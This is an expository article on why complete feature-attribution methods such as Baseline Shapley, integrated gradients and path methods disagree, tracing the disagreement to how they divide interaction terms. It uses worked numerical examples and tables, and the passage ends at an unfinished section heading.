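# Why complete attribution methods disagree: how paths, baselines and coalition values divide interaction effects

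## What does a complete attribution promise, and what does it leave open?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model is a function f that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns one number, the output. The features might be an applicant's income and age and the output a credit score, or the features might be pixels and the output a score for the label "dog". An attribution method takes the model and one input and gives each feature a number, called its attribution, which is that feature's share of the output.

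A feature's share of a prediction has to be measured from a starting point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue this from the way people assign blame. When we blame an event on a cause, we compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. A model has no built-in way to represent an absent pixel or an absent income, so the user has to supply a second input, the baseline, to stand for absence. They suggest a black picture for images and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that encode the words. If x is the explained input (the one whose prediction needs explaining) and x' is the baseline, the attributions divide the difference f(x) − f(x').

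Completeness is the requirement that the shares add up to that difference:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x')

If the reference is a distribution of inputs, the average output over that distribution replaces f(x'). Game theorists call completeness "efficiency". *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) calls it "local accuracy".

The requirement matters most when someone uses the output as a quantity. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit data. A customer who pays 70 more than the reference customer can reasonably ask for a list of amounts that adds up to 70. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) points out that completeness also gives each number a unit and a sign. An attribution of 3 means that the feature contributed an increase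 of 3 units, and −3 means a decrease of 3 units. But completeness is a single equation with one unknown per feature.

### Two rules from cost sharing

The requirement that shares add up to the total is older than machine learning. Accountants have long had to divide joint costs, such as the overheads of a factory that makes several products. Shubik (1984) writes in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs* that the accountant "wants the books to balance". In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the proceeds of a game among cooperating players, and in 1962 Shubik proposed that firms could use Shapley's axioms to assign joint costs. Attribution maps directly onto this problem, with the features as the players, the model as the cost function, and the attributions as the cost shares.

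Shapley's rule works with coalitions. A coalition S is a set of features that count as present while the rest count as absent, and its coalition value v(S) is the number that the method assigns to that situation. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The bracket is the change in value when feature i joins S. The factor in front is the probability that, if the features arrive in random order, exactly the members of S arrive before i. So there is a second way to write the same thing, often easier to compute by hand: line the features up in every one of the n! possible orders, record how much the value changes when feature i arrives, and take the average.

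None of this determines v(S). The simplest choice is to run the model with the features in S set to their values in x and the rest set to their values in x'. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) named the resulting method Baseline Shapley, which is known in cost sharing as the Shapley-Shubik method. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee had brought together earlier work that used Shapley values to explain predictions under the name SHAP, which became the standard label. They formally define v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S, so SHAP and Baseline Shapley share the formula above but can differ in the v(S) they use.

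The other rule began with *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968), the forerunner of their 1974 book, which extended the value to games with infinitely many players, each one negligible. This suits a cost that depends on continuous quantities, because every small unit of demand can be a player. A decade later, *Internal Telephone Billing Rates* used the idea to set fair rates that covered the full cost of a telephone service, which an organisation bought in bulk and many small users had to pay for.

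Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, carried both cost-sharing methods over to attribution. They dropped one assumption on the way. A cost function never falls when demand rises, whereas a model's output may well fall when a feature rises. In 2017 Sundararajan, Taly and Yan brought the Aumann-Shapley method to deep networks as integrated gradients, or IG:

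IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x' + t(x − x')) dt

IG averages the slope of f with respect to feature i alone along the straight line from the baseline to the explained input, then multiplies that average by the change in feature i. The output must change without jumps, which rules out ordinary decision trees. A tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so the slopes are zero almost everywhere and the attributions would add up to zero however much the output had changed. The slopes must also exist almost everywhere on the line, and they may not exist at a crease. For example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs entirely along the crease of max(x₁, x₂), the larger of two features, so IG is undefined for that line.

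The straight line is only one route. A path method uses any route γ(t) that starts at x' and ends at x:

aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) × γᵢ'(t) dt

where γᵢ'(t) is the speed at which feature i moves at time t. Every path method is complete, and the reason takes one line. By the chain rule, the integrands for all the features add up to the rate at which f changes along the route, and the integral of that rate is f(x) − f(x').

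Baseline Shapley belongs to the same family. Changing the features one at a time from their baseline values to their explained values follows an edge path, which runs along the edges of a box. Only one feature changes at each step, so it is credited with the whole change in output at that step. Baseline Shapley is therefore the average of n! path methods, one for each order of the features. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) emphasise this point in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*. Each of these path methods is complete, so their average is too.

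### Four complete answers to one question

A small model shows how far apart complete answers can be. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₁x₂²

with explained input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The outputs at the four corners are f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 0) = 2, f(0, 1) = 1 and f(1, 1) = 7, so the total to divide is 7.

Moving x₁ alone raises the output by 2, and moving x₂ alone raises it by 1. These main effects account for 3 of the total increase of 7. The remaining 4 comes from the interaction term, which contributes only when both features have moved.

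Baseline Shapley averages over the two orders in which the features can move. Feature x₁ adds 2 when it moves first and f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 6 when it moves second, for an average of 4. Feature x₂ adds 1 when it moves first and f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = 5 when it moves second, for an average of 3.

IG follows the straight line on which both features equal t at time t. The slope with respect to x₁ is 2 + 4x₂², or 2 + 4t² on the line, and its integral from 0 to 1 is 2 + 4/3 = 10/3. The slope with respect to x₂ is 1 + 8x₁x₂, or 1 + 8t² on the line, and its integral is 1 + 8/3 = 11/3.

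| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Larger share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | 4 | 3 | 7 | x₁ |
| Integrated gradients | 3.33 | 3.67 | 7 | x₂ |
| Edge path, x₁ first | 2 | 5 | 7 | x₂ |
| Edge path, x₂ first | 6 | 1 | 7 | x₁ |

Feature x₁ matters more under Baseline Shapley, while x₂ matters more under IG. Both calculations are correct and use the same model, input and baseline. Completeness is no basis for choosing between them because all four rows satisfy it, as would attributions of 100 and −93.

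A small change in how the interaction term is divided can reverse the ranking. Suppose x₁ receives its main effect of 2 plus a fraction s of the interaction term, and x₂ receives its main effect of 1 plus the rest. Then x₁ has the larger share whenever s is above 3/8. Baseline Shapley sets s at 1/2, which ranks x₁ first, and IG sets it at 1/3, which ranks x₂ first. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) analyze a similar function, x₁ + x₁x₂², and find the same fractions. The Shapley value divides the interaction term equally, while IG gives one third to x₁ and two thirds to x₂.

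The methods also disagree on other functions. For (x₁ + x₂)³, with explained input (5, 1) and baseline (0, 0), Sundararajan and Najmi obtain attributions of 180 and 36 from IG but 170 and 46 from Baseline Shapley. The gap is proportionally wider for min(x₁, x₂). With explained input (1, 3) and the same baseline, the output rises from 0 to 1. IG assigns all of this increase to x₁, the feature that limits the minimum, while Baseline Shapley assigns 1/2 to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed IG, call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

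An error in the literature shows that completeness is a weak check. For the same minimum with explained input (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi give Baseline Shapley attributions of 2.5 and −1.5. The correct attributions are again 1/2 each, because in either order the feature that moves first adds 0 and the feature that moves second adds 1. A completeness test would not have caught the error, since 2.5 and −1.5 also add up to 1.

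*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) describes a loan applicant with no checking account and a poor credit history, whose score would improve if both changed. Part of the improvement is a joint effect, which the Shapley rule splits equally between the two changes. Belahcen and Mussard object that if the joint effect only starts once the applicant has an account, the account should get a larger share. One can answer that the joint effect needs both changes by definition, and that nobody has to open the account gradually. Both positions are coherent, and both give amounts that add up to the total improvement.

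### Where complete methods must agree

Two more axioms, which IG and Baseline Shapley both satisfy, are enough to determine exactly where the methods can disagree. Dummy requires that a feature the model does not use gets zero attribution. Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of smaller models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Suppose now that the model is additive, meaning a constant plus a sum of functions of one feature each:

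f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

By linearity, we can attribute each piece separately and add the results. The constant uses no features, so by dummy every feature gets zero from it. The piece gᵢ uses only feature i, so by dummy every other feature gets zero from it, and by completeness feature i gets the entire change. The attribution of feature i must therefore be gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x'ᵢ). Ward and colleagues state this as a theorem with a similar proof. The functions gᵢ can be arbitrarily nonlinear, so nonlinearity alone does not cause disagreement. The cause is one feature's effect depending on the value of another.

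The same argument applies to the running example. By linearity, we can remove 2x₁, whose change of 2 must go to x₁, and x₂, whose change of 1 must go to x₂. Subtracting those amounts from each row of the table leaves the 4 from the interaction term, and the methods disagree only about how to divide it. Baseline Shapley gives x₁ and x₂ 2 each, IG gives them 1.33 and 2.67, and the edge paths give all 4 to the feature that moves last.

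A third common axiom, symmetry, rules out some methods. It requires equal shares for two features that are interchangeable in the model and have equal values in both the explained input and the baseline. A single edge path violates it. For the product x₁x₂, with the explained input at (1, 1) and the baseline at (0, 0), such a path gives 1 to whichever feature moves last and 0 to the other. IG and Baseline Shapley both satisfy symmetry, but it doesn't constrain how a method divides 4x₁x₂², because the two features play different roles there. Whether further axioms can single out one method is more contested.

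Ward and colleagues prove that IG and Baseline Shapley agree when the only interactions are plain products of two features. The methods disagree in this example because x₂ is squared in 4x₁x₂². If that term were 4x₁x₂, both methods would return 4 and 3, although the attributions from the two edge paths would differ as much as before.

Real models are seldom additive, and the choice of output to explain can matter as much as the choice of model. Logistic regression, a standard tool in credit scoring, is additive in the log-odds, which are a weighted sum of the features. The probability is an S-shaped function of that sum, so the features interact when one explains the probability instead, and the methods can then give different attributions.

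The agreement result also requires dummy and linearity to hold for the model itself. They can fail when v(S) is a conditional expectation, as in the formal definition of SHAP. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with the model y², which uses one feature, and a dataset in which a second feature x is 5 only when y is 5, so learning that x is 5 reveals y. The change to be explained is 22.5, and the method splits it equally between the two features, so x gets 11.25 although the model never uses it. Even an additive model can therefore receive two different explanations.

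### Four choices behind the numbers

For methods built on paths and coalitions, a complete attribution depends on several choices. The path is the route from the baseline to the explained input, and it accounts for the difference between IG and the two edge paths in the table. The baseline sets the total to be divided. In the running example, moving it from (0, 0) to (0, 1) reduces the total from 7 to 6, and all 6 goes to x₁ because x₂ no longer changes. The coalition value defines the model's output when some features are missing, either as one run on a mixed input or as an average over data.

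Finally, the sharing rule divides each interaction term among the features that produce it. This rule overlaps with the path, because a path implies shares, but one can also set the shares directly. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) classifies attribution methods by how they set these shares.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a similar list for a wider range of methods. They include the first three items, under the names path, reference and value function. They replace the sharing rule with the distribution of perturbed inputs, which matters for methods that fit a simple model around the explained input, and the conservation rule, which matters for methods that pass a score backwards through a network's layers. They conclude that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions, and the two-feature example with a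 total of 7 supports this.

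## What is an interaction effect, and in what shares can it be divided?

The interaction term of 4 in the two-feature example is the total of 7 minus the two main effects. Written with coalition values, the interaction term d of features 1 and 2 is

d(12) = v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅)

where v(12) is short for v({1, 2}) and v(∅) is the output at the baseline. Both v(1) and v(2) include the baseline output, so subtracting them removes it once too often, and the final v(∅) puts it back. For three features the corrections go one step further:

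d(123) = v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(∅)

The general rule for a group S is

d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. A coalition counts with a plus sign if it lacks an even number of the members of S and with a minus sign if it lacks an odd number. Mathematicians call this inclusion and exclusion, or the Möbius transform of v. In game theory the numbers d(S) are Harsanyi dividends, after John Harsanyi, who introduced them in 1959 as a payment that each coalition divides among its members.

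The terms can be negative. An example is the function max(x₁, x₂, x₃) with explained input (1, 1, 1) and baseline (0, 0, 0). Every coalition with at least one member has value 1, so each main effect is 1. Each pair has the term 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because adding the second feature to the first doesn't change the value. The group of three has the term 1 − 3 + 3 − 0 = 1. The seven terms add up to 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, the total change.

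The terms of all non-empty groups always add up to f(x) − f(x'), which follows from the definition of d(S). The formula for d(S) is equivalent to taking v(S) and subtracting the terms of all the smaller groups inside S, starting from d(∅) = v(∅), so v(S) is the sum of the terms of all groups inside S, including S itself. If S contains every feature, this sum is f(x). Subtracting the empty group's term, which is the baseline output f(x'), leaves f(x) − f(x') as the sum over the non-empty groups. With n features there are 2ⁿ − 1 such groups, more than a million for 20 features, and an attribution method has to compress their terms into n numbers.

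### From numbers to functions

So far each term is a number for one explained input. In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn keep the baseline fixed and let the explained input vary, so each term becomes a function, which they call the synergy function of the group. In the running example, with baseline (0, 0), the synergy functions are 2x₁ for the first feature, x₂ for the second and 4x₁x₂² for the pair. A group's synergy function depends only on the features in that group and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline value. Every function, smooth or not, splits into synergy functions in exactly one way.

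One could still ask whether some other bookkeeping would be just as good. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that there is none under four assumptions about a method that gives a number to every group of features:

- Completeness: the numbers for all non-empty groups add up to f(x) − f(x').
- Null feature: if the model does not use a feature, every group that contains the feature gets zero.
- Linearity of zero-valued functions: if a group gets zero from one model, adding that model to another leaves the group's number unchanged.
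- Baseline test: if the output stays constant however the features in a group vary, as long as all other features sit at their baselines, the group gets zero.

We can find what a group S gets by splitting the model into its synergy functions and considering each one. The synergy function of a group that lacks some member of S does not use that member, so S gets zero from it by the null-feature assumption. The synergy function of a larger group that contains S is zero as long as the features outside S stay at their baselines, so S gets zero from it by the baseline test. By the third assumption, adding these functions does not change what S gets, so only the synergy function of S itself matters. The same reasoning shows that no other group gets anything from that function, so by completeness S gets all of it.

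The definition depends most on the baseline test, which makes sense only if a baseline value means the feature is absent. In that case, a group of features that has no effect while all other features are at baseline has no effect by itself, and any effect it has alongside other features belongs to a larger group. This interpretation fails if the baseline is just another input. The product x₁x₂ is pure interaction when measured from (0, 0), but when measured from (1, 1) it also has two main effects. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn accept that some models may have no baseline that represents absence, and that attribution methods taken from game theory may then be the wrong tool.

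### Attribution as a sharing rule

Once the model is decomposed into synergy functions, three axioms limit how an attribution method can treat them. Linearity requires each feature's attribution for the model to be the sum of its attributions for the synergy functions. The dummy axiom requires that a feature get nothing from the synergy function of a group it does not belong to. Completeness requires that the members of a group together get the whole of its synergy function. A method that satisfies all three therefore divides each interaction term among its members and assigns each main effect, which has only one member, to its own feature.

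Economists arrived at this description more than once, long before it was needed in machine learning. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) traces it to papers that Vasil'ev published in Russian in 1975 and 1978 and to a 1977 paper by Hammer, Peled and Sorensen in a Belgian journal. The researchers who popularised the idea in 2000 did not know of Vasil'ev's work. Vasil'ev's theorem adds one axiom, weak positivity, under which no player gets a negative amount if no main effect or interaction term is negative. The rules that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, dummy and additivity are exactly those that give each member of a group a fixed, non-negative fraction of the group's term. In the running example, the terms 2, 1 and 4 are all positive, so weak positivity excludes attributions such as 100 and −93.

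The fractions are fixed for each group because coalition values give the model's output only at the corners of the box between the baseline and the explained input. If both features go from 0 to 1, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂² have the same values at those corners. A method that uses points inside the box, such as IG, can split the two differently.

The description also covers methods that nobody derived from axioms. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) rewrites the scores of fourteen methods, built on different heuristics, as weighted sums of single-feature effects and interaction effects. These effects are terms of a Taylor series, which are finer pieces than synergy functions. The paper also argues that some of the methods divide the effects in unreasonable proportions.

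### Equal shares

The Shapley value divides every term equally. To see why, consider a game in which only one group S has a non-zero term. A coalition is worth d(S) if it contains all of S and nothing otherwise. Now let the features arrive in random order. Nothing happens until the last member of S arrives, and that member gets the whole of d(S). Each member is equally likely to be last, so on average each gets d(S)/|S|. By linearity, the Shapley value of any game is

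φᵢ = Σ d(S) / |S|

where the sum runs over all groups S that contain feature i. In the running example this gives 2 + 4/2 = 4 for x₁ and 1 + 4/2 = 3 for x₂, as before. For the largest of three features it gives 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/3 each.

The argument for equal shares is that the interaction term disappears if any member of the group is removed, so all members are equally necessary and the coalition values give no reason to prefer one to another. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, add that giving all orders equal probability is the maximum-entropy choice, meaning it assumes the least about order. But they doubt that the usual axioms justify this choice for explaining models. They consider completeness the property that matters, since it ties the attributions to the quantity under study, and they think the sharing rule matters less than the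 choice of coalition value.

A user who does have information may want to build it in.

### Weights, orders and groups

Shapley himself considered unequal shares in 1953. In the weighted Shapley value each feature i has a positive weight wᵢ, and its share of a term is its weight divided by the total weight of the group:

φᵢ = Σ d(S) × wᵢ / (sum of the weights in S)

With weights 1 and 2, the 4 in the running example splits into 1.33 and 2.67, which happens to match IG's attributions for that model. The weights have to come from outside the game. Dehez gives the example of several wrongdoers who jointly harm a victim, where the weights could represent degrees of negligence.

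Guillermo Owen pointed out in 1968 that raising a player's weight can lower the player's payoff. This happens when interaction terms are negative. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), each main effect is 1 and the interaction term is −1. Equal weights give each feature 1/2. If x₁ has three times the weight of x₂, it gets three quarters of the interaction term and its attribution falls to 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, the opposite of what someone using weights to express importance would intend.

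The order in which features arrive can also set the shares. If the order is fixed, the last member of the group to arrive gets the whole term, just as each edge path in the running example gave all 4 to the feature that moved last. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, average over several orders with unequal probabilities, so a feature's share of a term is the probability that it arrives last among the group's members. The method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy for the coalition values, but not symmetry. A user who knows that some features cause others can allow only the orders in which causes come before their effects.

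Placing causes first gives the interaction terms to later features, which favors the causes when those terms are negative. Frye and colleagues define v(S) as a conditional expectation, so features that carry the same information have a negative interaction term. In the y² example of Sundararajan and Najmi, y and the unused feature x each account for the whole change of 22.5 alone, so their interaction term is −22.5. Equal sharing subtracts 11.25 from each. If y comes first, y keeps its 22.5 and x gets 22.5 − 22.5 = 0.

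Frye and colleagues tried this on census data, with a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They averaged the attributions over many people, so that they sum to the model's accuracy above a chance level. Under equal sharing, sex had a relatively small value. With the same network and data, but with age, sex, native country and race required to come before the other eight features, sex had the largest value, at roughly 3% of the accuracy. Sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and hours worked, and an early feature is credited with the information it carries about later ones.

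The order in which features are added should depend on the question. In a test with invented admissions data, the experimenters placed the applicant's choice of department before gender, so that gender got credit only for what it added once the department was known. Gender's value vanished in a dataset where gender affected admission only through the choice of department, but not in one where men also benefited from unrecorded referrals. Equal shares cannot distinguish the two cases, because gender generally gets a non-zero value in both. This is better evidence than the census result, since the experimenters knew the right answer.

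The order can also be chronological. For a network that detects epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, cut into 178 steps, time-ordered values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. Under equal sharing, the values varied by less than a factor of 10 over the whole recording. Each recording is an arbitrary snapshot, so its beginning isn't special. The early steps get the credit because they come first and the later ones add little. Time-ordered values can therefore help show how much of the signal the model needs, but they are misleading if read as showing where in the recording the seizure appears.

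Frye and colleagues warn that a wrong causal order would cancel the benefit, and that an expert should check the order. Users do not need to know the full order, because the R and Python package described in *shapr* (2025) accepts a partial one, in which some features share the same rank.

Grouping the features is a third source of shares. In the Owen value, the user first divides the features into blocs, for example by putting all the pixels of one object in the same bloc. The blocs arrive in random order, and the members of each bloc arrive in random order before the next bloc starts. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such indices, writes the probability of each coalition as a product of two Shapley weights, one for the order of the blocs and one for the order inside a bloc. This divides a single interaction term equally among the blocs that contain any of its features, then divides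 each bloc's part equally among the term's features in that bloc.

The product x₁x₂x₃, with explained input (1, 1, 1) and baseline (0, 0, 0), has a single interaction effect of 1, which belongs jointly to all three features. Equal sharing gives each feature 1/3. If x₁ and x₂ form a bloc, the bloc and x₃ each get 1/2, and x₁ and x₂ split the bloc's share equally, so the attributions are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Sharing in proportion to weights of 1, 1 and 2 gives the same result here, but the two rules would divide the product x₁x₃ differently.

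| Sharing rule | x₁x₂x₃: shares of x₁, x₂, x₃ | x₁x₃: shares of x₁, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (Shapley) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Weights 1, 1, 2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| Fixed order x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Blocs {x₁, x₂} and {x₃} | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

All the rules in the table are averages over orders of arrival, with different probabilities for the orders. Dehez reports that, under such averages, a feature's share cannot grow when the group grows. A rule that gives x₁ half of the term of {x₁, x₂} but all of the term of {x₁, x₂, x₃} is still complete and linear and respects dummy. No average over orders produces this rule, because if x₁ always arrives last of the three, it also always arrives after x₂ and would get all of the term of {x₁, x₂}.

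According to *Why Groups Matter* (2024), the Owen value keeps completeness, linearity, dummy, and symmetry within a bloc. It does not keep symmetry between features in different blocs. In the product, x₁ and x₃ play identical roles, but x₃ gets twice as much credit. It is reasonable for x₁ and x₂ to share one part if they are two columns that encode the same fact, but the extra credit for x₃ has no such justification if the blocs exist only to save computing time.

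Features are often grouped into blocs to save time, since exact Shapley values for 50 features need about 10¹⁵ coalition values. The Partition explainer in the SHAP software library arranges the features in a tree of blocs within blocs and computes Owen values down the tree. According to its documentation, exact computation takes time proportional to only the square of the number of features if the tree is balanced. *ShapBPT* (2026) credits this explainer with pioneering the approach for images, and *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) builds its tree from meaningful parts, splitting a car into components and then into pixels. The shares depend on the shape of the tree. For a product of four features that all go from 0 to 1, a balanced tree gives each feature 1/4, while a tree that splits off one feature at a time gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A user who does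 not look at the tree may mistake these differences for a property of the model.

### When the wiring of a network sets the shares

The same uneven result can arise without anyone choosing blocs. Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed as a fast approximation for neural networks, computes SHAP values for small components of the network, then combines them from the output back to the inputs with a chain rule like the one for derivatives.

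Sundararajan and Najmi use the product of three features to show that dividing credit one multiplication at a time can give different attributions for the same function. Suppose the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then multiplies the result by x₃. The final multiplication has two inputs, x₃ and the intermediate product, and each gets 1/2. x₁ and x₂ each get half of the intermediate product's share, so the attributions to x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the network first multiplies x₂ by x₃ instead, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both networks compute x₁x₂x₃ for every input, and Baseline Shapley applied to the whole function gives each feature 1/3 in both cases.

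For this function, the wiring has exactly the same effect as dividing the features into blocs. But the wiring depends on how the network happened to be built, and an intermediate product usually means nothing to the user, whereas a bloc of pixels may. The attributions remain complete because each step passes on exactly what it received. In general, wiring can affect the shares because the chain rule does not hold for Shapley values, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) points out. Averaging over all orders of three features is not the same as averaging over two orders at one step and then over two orders at the next.

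### Should features share in losses?

Every sharing rule so far treats negative terms like positive ones. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, argue that this undervalues features. They measure how two features i and j interact when the features in a set T are already present:

Iᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

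If T is empty, this is the interaction term of the pair. They then rewrite the Shapley value of feature i as its main effect plus a weighted sum of all its interactions:

φᵢ = v(i) − v(∅) + Σ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! × Iᵢⱼ(T)

where the sum runs over every other feature j and every set T without i and j. The weights are positive, so each negative interaction lowers the feature's value. If none is negative, the game is what economists call convex: players gain more from joining a larger coalition, and it makes sense for all of them to cooperate and divide the proceeds. Neural networks are not like that. Negative interactions arise when features are redundant or when the output is close to its ceiling.

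Their main example has eight features, each either 0 or 1:

f = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈)

Raising every feature from a baseline of 0 to 1 increases the output by 4 + 7 = 11. Feature 8 alone would increase it by 7 and feature 4 alone by 4. Yet the Shapley value of feature 8 is 2.5, while that of feature 4 is 3.25. Three other features have nearly the same effect as feature 8, which adds only 1 if any of them is raised before it.

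The Shapley ranking can be defended, although Chang and colleagues find it counterintuitive. Feature 8 matters more when each feature acts alone, but feature 4 matters more when all the features are present, because removing it from the full input lowers the output by 3, while removing feature 8 lowers it by 1. The Shapley value averages a feature's effect over both situations and everything in between.

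To fix this, they keep the formula but replace every negative Iᵢⱼ(T) with zero, and call the result Aggregated Positive Interactions (API). API equals the Shapley value in convex games. In the example, it gives feature 8 its main effect of 7 and feature 4 its main effect of 4.

Chang and colleagues deliberately give up completeness in API. In the same example, features 5, 6 and 7 get 6 each and features 1, 2 and 3 get 1 each, so the attributions across all features add up to 32, although the output rose by only 11. API also gives up linearity, which the paper does not mention. For example, when both features go from 0 to 1, API gives each feature 1/2 in the model x₁x₂ and 0 in the model −x₁x₂. The sum of the two models is zero everywhere, so API gives each feature 0, but linearity would require 1/2. API still satisfies dummy and symmetry, because an unused feature has no interactions and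 the formula treats interchangeable features alike.

Dropping losses can also hide a feature that matters. In the model x₁ − x₁x₂, the second feature cancels the effect of the first, so when x₁ is 1, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley value gives 1/2 to x₁ and −1/2 to x₂. API gives them 1 and 0, so x₂ appears to have no effect. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this risk for tasks where a fall in the output is meaningful, such as predicting a quantity, and suggest functions that shrink negative interactions without removing them.

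They tested API on image classifiers and on a language model that rates film reviews. They cut each image into 400 patches, restored the patches from highest attribution to lowest, and counted how many it took until the classifier's output probabilities almost matched those for the full image. API needed 203 patches on average, against 272 for KernelSHAP (a sampling method for Shapley values), 282 for their own Shapley approximation and 343 for IG. In a second test, which measured the classifier's score after adding the top 30% of patches or removing the bottom 30%, KernelSHAP sometimes did better. They suspect the cause is the gradient shortcut they use to estimate interactions. For one negative review, API highlighted the whole phrase "can hardly be taken seriously on any level", while the Shapley approximation highlighted only "hardly be".

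The patch counts are good evidence that API finds a small set of patches that is enough for the classifier's decision. But they depend only on how a method ranks the patches, so multiplying all of its attributions by ten would leave the counts unchanged. A better ranking therefore doesn't give the insurance customer the list they want, in which the amounts add up to 70.

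## How does the path decide who gets credit for an interaction?

A path method divides an interaction term using the slopes along its path, not only the outputs at the corners of the box between the baseline and the explained input. With two features, one can draw the split as two areas.

### The area under the path

With x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical axis, if both features increase from the baseline to the explained input, the baseline is the lower left corner of a rectangle and the input is the upper right corner. A monotone path between them, on which neither feature ever decreases, divides the rectangle into a region below the path and a region above it.

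The mixed partial derivative, f₁₂ = ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, is what matters in each region. It is the rate at which the slope for x₁ changes as x₂ changes, and it is zero everywhere if the two features do not interact.

Suppose the path has reached the point (p, q) and x₁ moves right by a tiny amount dp. A path method credits x₁ with dp times the slope at that point. The slope at height q equals the slope at the bottom edge plus whatever it gained on the way up:

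∂f/∂x₁(p, q) = ∂f/∂x₁(p, x'₂) + ∫ f₁₂(p, s) ds

where s runs from x'₂ to q. Now add up all the small moves. The bottom-edge slopes add up to the main effect of x₁, whatever the path. Each integral covers a thin vertical strip from the bottom edge up to the path, and the strips together fill the region below it. So

a₁ = main effect of x₁ + integral of f₁₂ over the region below the path

The same argument with horizontal strips, starting from the left edge, gives

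a₂ = main effect of x₂ + integral of f₁₂ over the region above the path

The integral of f₁₂ over the whole rectangle is the interaction term, so the path divides exactly that term and nothing else.

In the running example, f = 2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₁x₂², the slope for x₁ is 2 + 4x₂², so f₁₂ = 8x₂. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is the diagonal of a square. Below the diagonal, the vertical strip at x₁ runs from height 0 to height x₁. Integrating f₁₂ over that strip gives 4x₁², and integrating again from x₁ = 0 to 1 gives 4/3, which is IG's share of the interaction term for x₁. The region above the diagonal gives x₂ the remaining 8/3. The two triangles have the same area, but x₂ gets more because f₁₂ increases with height and more of the upper triangle lies near the top of the square.

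The edge path that moves x₁ first follows the bottom edge and then the right edge. No part of the square lies below it, so x₂ gets all 4. The edge path that moves x₂ first follows the left edge and then the top edge. The whole square lies below it, so x₁ gets all 4.

For every split between these extremes, there is a path that produces it. On the curve x₂ = x₁ᵏ, for example, the strip at x₁ contributes 4x₁²ᵏ, so x₁ gets 4/(2k + 1) of the interaction term. This is 4/3 when k = 1, as under IG, and 2 when k = 1/2, as under Baseline Shapley. The two features tie at 3.5 each when k = 5/6, which bends the curve only slightly away from the straight line.

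The derivation also shows how IG can detect an interaction that doesn't affect the function's values at the corners. The function x₁x₂(x₂ − 1) is zero at all four corners of the same square, so Baseline Shapley gives both features 0. Its mixed partial derivative is 2x₂ − 1, which is negative in the lower half of the square and positive in the upper half. This derivative integrates to zero over the whole square but not over each triangle, so IG gives −1/6 to x₁ and 1/6 to x₂. For the same reason, a feature can receive a negative share of a positive interaction term. In a heart-disease example from Belahcen and Mussard, a close relative of IG gives cholesterol a share of −0.0044 in an interaction term of 0.0103, while equal sharing gives it 0.0034.

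### Three or more features

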